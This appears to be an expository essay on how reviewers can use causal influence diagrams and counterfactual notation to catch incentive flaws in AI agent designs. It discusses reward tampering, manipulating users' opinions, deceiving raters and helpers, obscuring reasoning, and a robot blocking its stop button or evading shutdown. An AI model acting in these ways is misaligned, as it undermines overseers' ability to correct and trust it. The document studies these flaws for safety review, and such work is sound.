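# Which formal notations help reviewers catch incentive flaws in agent designs

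## What an incentive flaw is and how catching one is measured

An incentive flaw is a feature of an AI agent's objective or surroundings that makes unwanted behaviour the best way to score well. A common example is a recommender system scored on clicks, which can do well by learning what its users like or by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to predict. Nobody asked for the nudging, but the objective does not penalise it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes this risk as its starting case.

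Engineers find some of these flaws by running the agent and watching what happens. A reviewer can also look for them before the agent runs by reading its design. Designers can write the design in any of several notations, which are systems of symbols with fixed rules of meaning, such as a diagram language, a logic or a table format. There appears to be no published experiment that gives reviewers diagrams of an agent's incentives and counts the flaws they catch. Most of the evidence on which notations help reviewers comes from people reading other things, and how far it applies to agent designs is a matter of judgement.

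Reviewers at AI laboratories now face this task routinely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the life of a frontier model into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, as an aspiration. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), which holds that a safety case can properly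 address how far training pipelines encourage deception. Anyone who approves a training run is vouching, among other things, for what the run rewards. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four outside organisations independently evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring.

### A small agent and its score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the set-up with a small grid containing an agent, rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent walks from cell to cell and pushes whatever is in front of it.

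The *state* is the position of everything on the grid at one moment. An *action* is a step in one direction. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The *reward function* assigns a number at each step, which here is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks in it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward.

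Many formulations also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, and add up the results to get the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a diamond, once in the goal area, stays there permanently and earns 1 at every step. The return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29 if the diamond arrives at step 3, and 5.31 if it arrives at step 6. Other things being equal, the best policy therefore takes the shorter route.

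Now suppose the short route also pushes a rock into the goal area, while the six-step route leaves the rocks alone. A rock there subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, which cancels out the diamond's reward, so the short route earns nothing. The best policy then takes the six-step route, as the designer wanted.

### Structural and quantitative flaws

Suppose the designer sets a rock penalty of 0.2 where 1 was needed. The short route now earns 0.8 per step from step 3, for a return of 5.83. This beats the other route's 5.31, so the agent pushes the rock in. This is a *quantitative flaw*, in which the reward function covers the right things in the wrong amounts. A penalty of 0.5 would also have been wrong, but harmless, because the short route would then return only 3.65. The agent's choice changes at a penalty of about 0.27. A reviewer cannot get that figure from the reward formula alone,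 because it also depends on the discount and the lengths of the two routes.

Wrong reward weights also affect trained agents unevenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty reward functions across four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. Four of the functions had wrong weights, but by the paper's tally only one, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led to bad behaviour. The tally records no misalignment in an Atari game where the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, yet longer training first improved and then damaged the result the designers wanted. A finding of no harm is therefore provisional, because whether a wrong weight matters can depend on the agent's strength.

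Other faulty rewards in the same work measured the wrong thing. In a highway simulation, the goal was short commutes, while the reward measured average speed. Small models let a car merge from the on-ramp. Larger models stopped it on the ramp, because the many cars on the main road then never had to slow down. Average speed and average commute time both rose. A flaw of this type falls between the two classes. A reviewer can see from a list of rewarded quantities that speed has replaced commuting time, but whether the swap does harm again depends on the numbers. Three of the four such swaps that Pan and colleagues tried were harmful.

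A *structural flaw* lets the agent gain by influencing something it should leave alone. For example, the grid could contain one diamond, three rocks, and a computer terminal in the corner from which the agent can edit its own reward function. Without editing the function, the agent can earn at most 1 per step. If it first edits the function so that rocks count as plus one, it can earn up to 4. Changing the penalty for rocks does not fix this, since the agent can overwrite any penalty the designer chooses. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering and distinguish it from "gaming", where the agent exploits a poor rule without interfering with the reward process, as with the car on the ramp.

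The recommender has the same kind of flaw as the terminal, but it involves the users' tastes instead of the code. Farquhar and colleagues call such parts of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and that deliberately influencing them easily does damage. Political beliefs may be one example. The market price of an asset is another, since moving it on purpose may be illegal. A better reward function is little help in these cases, because someone would have to specify which political beliefs users should end up with. Farquhar and colleagues would instead remove any incentive for the agent to influence those beliefs.

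Reviewers need to look in different places for the two classes of flaw. A sketch of causes and effects can show the route from action to terminal to reward without any numbers. Causal influence diagrams, which mark an agent's decisions and rewards on such a sketch, are designed to show routes like this. But the sketch looks the same whether the penalty for a rock is 0.2 or 1. A notation that works well for one class of flaw may therefore not help with the other, and an experiment on one class provides little evidence about the other.

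### Why verification does not replace validation

Both classes involve a gap between what the objective rewards and what somebody wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines this gap exactly. A person has a set of expectations, each limiting how often the agent should be in certain states; the simplest kind is "never in the unsafe state". A reward function that satisfies the person is still misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal under it in the real world breaks at least one expectation. The definition depends on the expectations as well as the design, so nobody can find the flaw by studying the design alone.

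Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must or must not do. *Validation* is judging whether that specification captures what people want. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes the distinction from an IEEE standard and describes validation as an inherently human task. In the grid, a verification tool could prove that the trained agent earns the highest return available with a rock penalty of 0.2. The proof would be correct, and a better-trained agent would pass the check more easily, but there would be a rock in the goal area.

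The tool also does not detect when users misunderstand a property they have written. It checks the property as written. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

It helps if the designer also writes down the intent and verifies the objective against it. For example, a rule that no rock may ever enter the goal area would immediately expose the penalty of 0.2. But that rule doesn't cover the terminal, and somebody has to notice the omission. A person still has to validate the written intent, though it may be shorter and clearer than the objective.

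### Where a review can fail

A reviewer can miss a flaw because the written model of the design is wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe end state by pressing one of two switches, but who has mixed up the switches. Every reward function that looks right to this supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state. A colleague with the same belief could read the design correctly and find no flaw. A careful reader would likewise miss the flaw if a diagram left out the arrow from the agent to the terminal. Expertise doesn't rule out such errors, since experts also write faulty rewards.

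The reviewer may also misread the notation. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a research talk on robot planning. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of the logic, noticed.

A reviewer who understands every symbol must still draw the right inference. Hurley and colleagues asked people whether a specification guaranteed that an agent would win a simple grid game. Some participants had to give three winning routes that obeyed the specification before they could call it valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. In the group that got no feedback on its routes, when a specification did allow a loss, wrong answers came with rule-abiding routes more often than right answers did. The participants who gave rule-abiding routes but answered wrongly seem to have understood the rules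 well enough to follow them, but missed the losing route those rules allowed.

Finally, a reviewer can see the flaw and accept it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve as a rubber stamp, and Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could also become rubber stamps. They base this on the history of other industries rather than on measurement, but a clearer diagram seems unlikely to help a reviewer whose job is to approve.

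These failures compound. If a review gets each of the four steps right nine times in ten, and the steps fail independently, it catches about 66% of flaws (0.9⁴). A notation that made reading and inference perfect would raise this only to 81%. An experiment that gives participants a finished, accurate description and asks for a verdict tests only those two steps. It doesn't test whether the notation helps people build the right model or raise objections.

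### Detection rates and false alarm rates

To measure how well reviewers catch flaws, an experimenter needs designs already known to be flawed or sound. The usual method is to put a flaw, called a *seeded flaw*, into a design on purpose. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of flawed designs they mark as flawed, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of sound designs they mark as flawed.

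Many studies report overall accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on how many of the designs are flawed. With D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and p for the flawed share,

accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

Take a reviewer who passes 80% of sound designs and 70% of flawed ones, so that D is 30% and F is 20%. Out of 100 designs:

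| | 50 designs flawed | 10 designs flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed designs caught | 15 | 3 |
| Flawed designs missed | 35 | 7 |
| Sound designs passed | 40 | 72 |
| Sound designs flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 75% |

The reviewer performs equally well in both columns, missing 70% of the flaws in each. Accuracy is 20 points higher in the second column because there are more sound designs to approve. Only ten of its hundred designs are flawed, so someone who approved everything unread would score 90%. The reviewer's warnings also become less reliable as flaws get rarer, with 15 of 25 correct in the first column and 3 of 21 in the second. Experimenters choose the share of flawed designs, often one half for convenience, and nobody knows the share among real agent designs. An accuracy figure from the laboratory therefore can't be applied unchanged to real reviews. The catch rate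 and false-alarm rate are more likely to carry over, although a reviewer who rarely sees a flaw may look less carefully.

Average accuracy can hide how often reviewers miss invalid specifications, which are the errors that matter most for safety. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a capture-the-flag game, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of valid and invalid ones. Average accuracy was 45%, but participants were mostly right about the valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed their side to lose.

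The detection rate alone can also mislead, because a reviewer who flags every design catches every flaw. A notation that only makes reviewers nervous will raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. False alarms can also do harm. OpenAI has said that its stricter evidence requirements slow down releases, and a reviewer who keeps stopping sound designs may lose the authority to stop any. A fair comparison of two notations needs both rates for each.

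Even then, a reviewer can reach the correct verdict by luck. In Hurley and colleagues' no-feedback group, about a third of the routes participants offered as evidence violated the specification, so some correct verdicts of "invalid" may have rested on behaviour the specification ruled out. An experiment can separate lucky verdicts from sound ones by asking reviewers to point to the flaw as well as vote.

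## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives they show

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of an agent's decisions, the quantities that earn it reward, and the causes and effects that link them. A CID contains no numbers, so a reviewer can use it before anyone has settled the weights in the reward function. Researchers have proved exactly which incentives a CID can rule out, but the proofs do not cover whether people draw and read the graphs correctly.

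### From decision analysis to agent design

Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1981 to model the choices of a single decision maker under uncertainty, according to *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013). Analysts used them to help people decide, for example by working out what a piece of information was worth. Some arrows could show that two uncertain quantities were statistically related without implying that one caused the other.

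*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) followed Judea Pearl's work on causal models in requiring every arrow in a diagram to represent a causal effect. It used the diagrams to examine what a trained system would gain from observing or controlling parts of its surroundings. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) described four kinds of incentive and gave a test for each that needs only the diagram.

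### What the diagram contains

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its arrows have a direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. It has three kinds of node:

- *Decision nodes*, usually rectangles, are the agent's choices.
- *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, are the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. In *Agent Incentives* no arrow may leave a utility node.
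- *Chance nodes*, usually circles or ovals, are all the other variables.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable directly affects another, and leaving the arrow out means that there is no direct effect. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which some papers draw as a dotted line. It means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses. Without the link, the agent can't observe the variable, although it may be able to infer it from something else.

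The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how. The full model behind it, a *structural causal influence model*, adds a function for every chance and utility node. This function sets the node's value from its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it, and from a random term that covers whatever the model leaves out. The random terms are independent of one another. For a recommender, let D be the posts it shows, O the user's opinion and U the number of clicks. The functions are then

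O = f(D, ε₁) and U = g(D, O, ε₂).

D has no function until training produces one, the policy. The diagram records only which variables are inputs to f and g, so one diagram fits many different models.

### When an observation is redundant

Three of the four tests depend on whether an observation could tell the agent anything useful. In Everitt and colleagues' 2019 example, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It does have a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone. The arrows are:

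- activity → step count → distance estimate
- step count → recommendation ← distance estimate
- activity → fitness ← recommendation

The step count is useful evidence of activity, but the distance estimate adds no information because it is calculated, with added noise, from a number the system already has.

A rule called *d-separation* gives the same answer from the arrows alone. Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and a set Z of variables with known values. Z blocks the path if either of these holds:

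- The path contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) whose middle variable B is in Z.
- The path contains a collider (A → B ← C), and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

Colliders behave differently because knowing an effect makes its possible causes dependent. If a burglar alarm goes off, news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely. When Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given Z, whatever functions relate the variables.

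An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. One path leads from the distance estimate back through the step count to activity and then to fitness. Observing the step count blocks this path, and either the step count or the recommendation blocks every other path, so the distance estimate is nonrequisite. The step count is requisite because its path through activity to fitness is open.

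Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction*, or reduced graph. Here, this removes only the link from the distance estimate to the recommendation. The agent loses nothing, because there is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links.

A reviewer can do this check by hand, using the procedure that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019. The reviewer marks the decision and every observation except the one being tested, then follows the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node. From there, the reviewer tries to reach the tested observation. The reviewer starts by moving backwards along arrows and may switch to forward moves at any point, but may not pass through a marked node. If a forward move arrives at a marked node, the reviewer turns round and moves backwards again. The observation is requisite if the reviewer can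 reach it.

### The four incentives

A directed path, in the tests below, follows the arrows forwards all the way.

| Incentive on a variable X | Meaning | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | The agent could score higher by observing X before it decides than by not observing it | X is requisite once the diagram has an information link from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy makes the decision depend on X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
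| Value of control | The agent could score higher if it could also choose how X behaves | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision can change the agent's score by way of X | The original diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

Value of information applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since the agent can't observe the results of a choice before making it.

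*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an example in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average. Seeing the coin first would raise this to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. Being able to set the coin to heads would also raise it to 1, so the value of control is also 0.5. But the guess can't affect the coin, so the diagram has no path from the guess to the coin, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the coin.

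The 2019 work had no equivalent of this last concept. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that under the 2019 definitions, a chess program always had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. A reviewer who flagged every variable with value of control would flag many that the agent can't influence.

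The exact definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the recommender shows the posts it normally would, but the user's opinion is what it would have become after some other posts, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if, under every optimal policy, some choice of d changes the expected number of clicks.

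Response incentives matter when a decision should depend on something, such as a shutdown button, or should not. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. Gender affects neither. The minimal reduction drops the link from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school, so a directed path still runs from race to the prediction. The design therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. A simpler test from fairness research flags any attribute upstream of the decision, so it would flag both.

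Withholding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race. Checking for value of information gives the opposite result for both designs. In the original design, race has no value of information because the high school already supplies anything useful that race could add, but race may have some once the high school is withheld. Reviewers therefore need to choose the test that fits their concern.

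### What a positive test means

All four tests are *sound* and *complete*. A test is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from every model that fits the diagram. It is complete if every incentive it doesn't rule out is present in at least one such model. No other test that uses only the graph could rule out more. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing functions that produce the incentive, but a real design may have very different functions.

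Suppose a recommender can show a user either a neutral post or a polarising one. A calm user would click 5 times on the neutral post and 4 times on the polarising one. The polarising post also agitates the user, and an agitated user makes k extra clicks on any post.

| k | Clicks if neutral | Clicks if polarising | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Best post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
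| 0 | 5 | 4 | Absent | Neutral |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Present | Neutral |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Present | Polarising |

The three cases have the same diagram. In the middle case, agitation alone would raise clicks on the neutral post from 5 to 5.5, so the incentive exists. But it is too weak to make up for the polarising post's lower appeal, so the agent leaves the user calm. The best choice changes only when k passes 1. A positive test therefore means that an incentive is possible, and even an actual incentive may not lead to manipulation.

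Carey cites a result that two variables with an open path between them are statistically dependent in almost all models. But an observation can predict the score without changing which choice is best, in which case the agent gains nothing from it. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that a positive test nearly always means a real incentive.

If the diagram is correct and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the test for instrumental control incentives detects every structural flaw it covers. Its false alarm rate could be high, depending on how many harmless designs contain the same kind of path. For example, the test always flags clicks, even though raising them is the recommender's job. The diagram doesn't mark which variables the agent should leave alone, so the reviewer has to supply that list.

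### A recommender with and without the path

The recommender in *Agent Incentives* has a few more variables. The user starts with some original opinions, from which the system has built a model. It uses the model to choose posts. The posts then influence the user's opinions, and the influenced opinions affect the clicks. Everitt and colleagues compare this design with one whose reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. If the same model of the original opinions supplies both the agent's observation and the prediction, the arrows are as follows:

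| Arrow | Reward is clicks | Reward is predicted clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original opinions → model | Yes | Yes |
| Model → posts | Yes | Yes |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Posts → influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Posts → reward | Yes | Yes |
| Influenced opinions → reward | Yes | No |
| Model → reward | No | Yes |

A reviewer of the click design starts with its one information link, from the model to the posts. A path leads from the model back to the original opinions, then forward to the influenced opinions and on to clicks. The agent observes nothing on this path that would block it, so the link is requisite. The minimal reduction is therefore the same as the full diagram.

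The reviewer then follows the arrows forward from the posts. One route goes straight to clicks, and the other reaches them through the influenced opinions, which therefore admit an instrumental control incentive. Nudging users towards more predictable tastes, for instance with posts that stir up strong feelings, would use this route. The original opinions and the model have value of control but no instrumental control incentive, since neither is downstream of the posts.

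In the second design, the posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. This removes both the instrumental control incentive on the opinions and their value of control. The direct path from posts to reward remains, so the agent still gains by choosing posts that the original user would have clicked. A directed path also still runs from the original opinions through the model to the posts, which lets the agent tailor its choices as the designers wanted.

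Users' opinions may still shift as a side effect. The test for instrumental control incentives ignores side effects, so Carey defines a broader *impact incentive* that includes them. Path-specific objectives, which leave chosen causal paths out of the agent's score, have a similar limitation. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that these objectives don't prevent echo chambers.

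### One missing arrow

The second design removes the incentive to influence opinions only if the click model predicts what the original user would have done. Suppose the engineers retrain the model every month on clicks from people who have already read months of recommended posts. This month's posts then influence opinions, which shape next month's click model and therefore next month's reward, so the incentive returns. An engineer who drew the diagram from a design document that didn't mention retraining would leave out the arrow from opinions to the later model, and the test would not reveal the problem. Everitt and colleagues warn against a predictor that learns the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

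The analysis of the first design is just as fragile. The diagram shows the flaw only because it includes two arrows, one from posts to influenced opinions and one from influenced opinions to clicks. If either were omitted, the route would disappear, and a reviewer who applied the test correctly would still approve the design.

Comparing the diagram with logged data may not expose the error. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams of the same situation that agree on the data under every policy, though only one has an arrow from a variable X to the agent's utility. This can happen if X always copies the decision and the utility copies X, because the data then look the same as if the utility depended directly on the decision. Only the diagram with the arrow shows an instrumental control incentive on X, but both count as causal under older definitions for influence diagrams. To choose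 between them, someone has to know the mechanism or change X while holding the decision fixed.

When a reviewer is looking for instrumental control incentives, an unnecessary arrow is a safer mistake than a missing one, since extra arrows can only add routes and so cause false alarms. This is a reason to draw an arrow when in doubt, but it doesn't apply to information links when the reviewer is using the other tests, because a link that doesn't exist in the real system can make another observation look redundant, just as access to the high school made race look useless to the grade predictor.

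### What the structure leaves out

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The first is that the tests don't compare the strengths of incentives. This matters for agents that learn from human ratings. The rater has to see the agent's behaviour to score it, so there is a route from the behaviour through the rater's judgement to the score. One proposed remedy, *scalable oversight*, gives the rater a helper agent that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. This may make deception harder, but as Ward and colleagues note, the route through the rater remains, and the agent now also has an incentive to deceive the helper. The test gives a positive result with or without the helper, so a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the helper is worth having.

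Causal influence diagrams also assume that the causal structure is known. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph. Everitt and colleagues argue, however, that many arrows follow directly from how engineers build the agent and its objective. That seems right for the inputs to a reward formula, which a reviewer can read in the code. It is less convincing for the effect of posts on opinions, where the designer has to guess or run a study.

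Finally, causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. For example, an agent that installs a new tool halfway through a task may gain ways to get its reward that the original diagram doesn't show.

The choice of decision node can also change whether a diagram shows an incentive flaw. Ward and colleagues consider a tool that interprets a network's internal activity and reports it to the human rater. If the reviewer marks the agent's outward behaviour as the decision, the interpretation is not downstream of it, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the interpretation. If the internal activity is the decision, that incentive exists, and the agent could gain by obscuring its reasoning. Ward and colleagues choose between the two by asking what retraining with different feedback would change. It would change how the network produces its internal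 activity, but not how that activity turns into behaviour, so the internal activity is the decision. A reviewer who marked the behaviour, which may seem the more natural choice, would miss the incentive to obscure reasoning.

Some flaws show up as a missing arrow in an accurate diagram. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward. The developers want the agent to report its best guess, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce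 an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

A reviewer can spot the danger in the diagram by looking for variables that matter to people but have no arrow into the reward. The incentive tests are less help here because a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive has to be present under every optimal policy, and an honest policy and an evaluator-pleasing one can both earn the maximum reward in training.

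### Several decisions and several agents

The four tests are for diagrams with one decision. These diagrams are enough for supervised learning, and for reinforcement learning if the choice of a whole policy is treated as the decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that treating the policy as one decision works only with a single agent and no longer shows which step of a task an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to study one decision while holding the policies for all the others fixed, but in reality those policies may adapt.

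Their example is a common training method in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is how well its scores predict the real reward. An action affects the state of the world and the reward, but no arrow leads from the state to the critic's score of that action, so the single-agent test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because training adjusts the critic's scores to match the rewards that follow. A reviewer with an accurate diagram would therefore miss the incentive. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues propose using the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system would adapt to the change under study.

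*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the best result so far for one agent with several decisions. It proves that an existing graphical test for value of information is complete for *soluble* diagrams. Carey explains that these are, roughly, diagrams in which the agent forgets nothing that would help with a later decision. In classic influence diagrams, the agent was often assumed to forget nothing at all, which *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) calls the no-forgetting principle. Carey's thesis extends the theory to some insoluble diagrams but doesn't reach a complete test. A language-model agent that drops old material from its working memory could well require an insoluble diagram.

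When a diagram includes several agents, each decision and utility node must be assigned to one of them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with first combining Pearl's causal models with game theory, in *multi-agent influence diagrams*. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) applies these diagrams to military deterrence. In the multi-agent version of its example, the adversary's choice whether to attack is a decision node and the adversary has its own utility node, so an analyst can work out how the adversary would respond to a change in the defender's policy. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) derive a game from a causal model, and each move in the game is an intervention on one of the agents' variables. Both approaches can represent a critic or an opponent that adapts,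 but the reviewer has to reason about several agents' strategies as well as trace paths.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that turns a causal graph and a breakdown of what is valuable into an influence diagram. For each variable that contributes value of its own, the algorithm adds a utility node, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. This automates the drawing, but the algorithm can't supply a causal arrow that its input graph lacks.

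In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent drafts a CID of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. The paper argues that writing down the decision process this way lets outsiders verify it. But a reviewer would have to rely on the agent under review to have included every relevant arrow.

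## Notations for counterfactuals in agent designs

A causal influence diagram describes one world, but some safety designs make the agent plan in a world that deliberately differs from the real one. For example, a robot might choose its actions by simulating a future in which its stop button does nothing. A reviewer has to know how the simulated world differs, and an ordinary diagram may not show it. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Koen Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of an agent with a safety layer that suppresses the agent's incentive to interfere when people update its goals. The same diagram fitted the unsafe agent without the layer equally well.

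Other designs score the agent by what would have happened in a different world. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. One remedy is to reward a drink only if the customer would have had a wristband had the robot checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands then earns nothing, though always checking IDs would still score badly because the robot is penalized for hassling people.

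### A robot with a stop button

The philosopher Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He traces the problem to *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model it as a chain of causes, which also fits a factory robot:

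first choice (D₁) → button signal (H) → decision to obey (D₂) → shutdown (S) → reward (R)

The signal is either *stop* or *go*, and the reward is the number of parts the robot makes in a shift. For simplicity, assume that the robot obeys any signal that reaches it, and that a stopped robot makes no parts. Its first choice has three options:

- Work fast. This makes 10 parts, but half the time a fault cuts the number to 2.
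- Work carefully. This makes 7 parts and causes no faults.
- Work carefully and block the button. This makes 6 parts, and the signal is always *go*.

The supervisor presses the button after any fault, and also on half of all shifts for unrelated reasons. The robot then makes 2.5 parts on average if it works fast, 3.5 if it works carefully and 6 if it blocks the button, so a robot rewarded for parts blocks it.

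### Do-notation and subscripts

In Judea Pearl's notation, do(H = go) means replacing whatever normally determines the signal with the constant *go*, while every other mechanism stays the same. This is different from looking only at the shifts on which the signal happened to be *go*:

| Option | E[R] | E[R \| H = go] | E[R \| do(H = go)] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 2.5 | **10** | 6 |
| Careful | 3.5 | 7 | **7** |
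| Careful, button blocked | **6** | 6 | 6 |

E stands for the average, and bold marks the best option under each objective. In the middle column, a *go* signal is evidence that no fault occurred, because the supervisor would have pressed the button after a fault. The average therefore excludes the fast method's faults. The average in the last column includes them, because the signal is *go* whether or not a fault occurs.

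Two published designs differ in whether they condition on H = go or intervene to set it. *Utility indifference* compensates the agent for being stopped, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a button press. Carey and Everitt explain that such an agent makes its first choice as if maximising E[R | H = go], so this robot would work fast and cause faults. *Causal indifference* uses do(H = go) instead, so the robot would work carefully. It also adds a term for do(H = stop), which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. A utility-indifferent agent has no such reason and may build helper machines that ignore the button.

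The reader has to supply the causal graph, because the formula doesn't show which mechanisms remain in place after the change. Reviewers can also miss an error caused by leaving out the "do". Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S = off | do(H = stop)) = 1, meaning that the agent would certainly shut down if it received a stop signal. A weaker condition, without the "do", requires only that the agent never keeps running after receiving a stop signal. A robot that would ignore the signal but has blocked the stop button meets this weaker condition, because the signal never arrives.

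The compensation in utility indifference can hide a different error. One version adds an offset to the utility for shutting down, equal to the best expected normal utility minus the best expected shutdown utility. According to the LessWrong page *utility indifference*, this version is now believed to be flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Reviewers can treat the subtraction as a warning sign, since the offset grows when the agent's prospects of shutting down well get worse.

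Subscripts are for statements that combine two worlds. S with the subscript H = stop, written S_{H=stop}, means what S would have been if the signal had been *stop*. The probability that nobody pressed the button but the robot would have shut down if somebody had is

P(H = go, S_{H=stop} = off).

An ordinary do-expression applies its change to every variable in the expression, so it can't state a counterfactual in which the change applies to only some of them. In counterfactual notation, subscripts can contain further subscripts, which the reader has to read from the inside out.

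A reviewer who moves between papers could easily misread a subscript, because Pearl's shows the change being made and Holtman's shows which diagram a variable belongs to. Other authors mark variables in the altered world with a star. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) uses stars, subscripts and "do" for the same quantity in a single equation.

### Twin graphs

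A *twin graph*, or twin network, draws the actual and altered worlds together. Balke and Pearl introduced the method in 1994, according to *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021). The steps are:

1. Draw the causal graph of the actual world.
2. Copy every variable and mark the copy with a star.
3. In the copy, delete the arrows into the variable to be changed and give it a fixed value.
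4. Connect both copies to the same random terms, so that chance events are the same in both worlds.

Carey and Everitt draw the stop-button designs with a similar pair of rows. The first row shows the real chain from the agent's choice to the human's utility. The agent's reward appears only in the second row, where the signal has a fixed value. No path runs from the agent's choice through the real signal to its reward, so the agent has no incentive to control the signal.

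*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin graph to represent a question-answering system. If people trust such a system, a prediction that a company's stock will be worthless could bankrupt the company and so come true. The proposed system earns its reward in a counterfactual world where nobody reads the answer. The twin graph has no path from the answer through the real world to the reward, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

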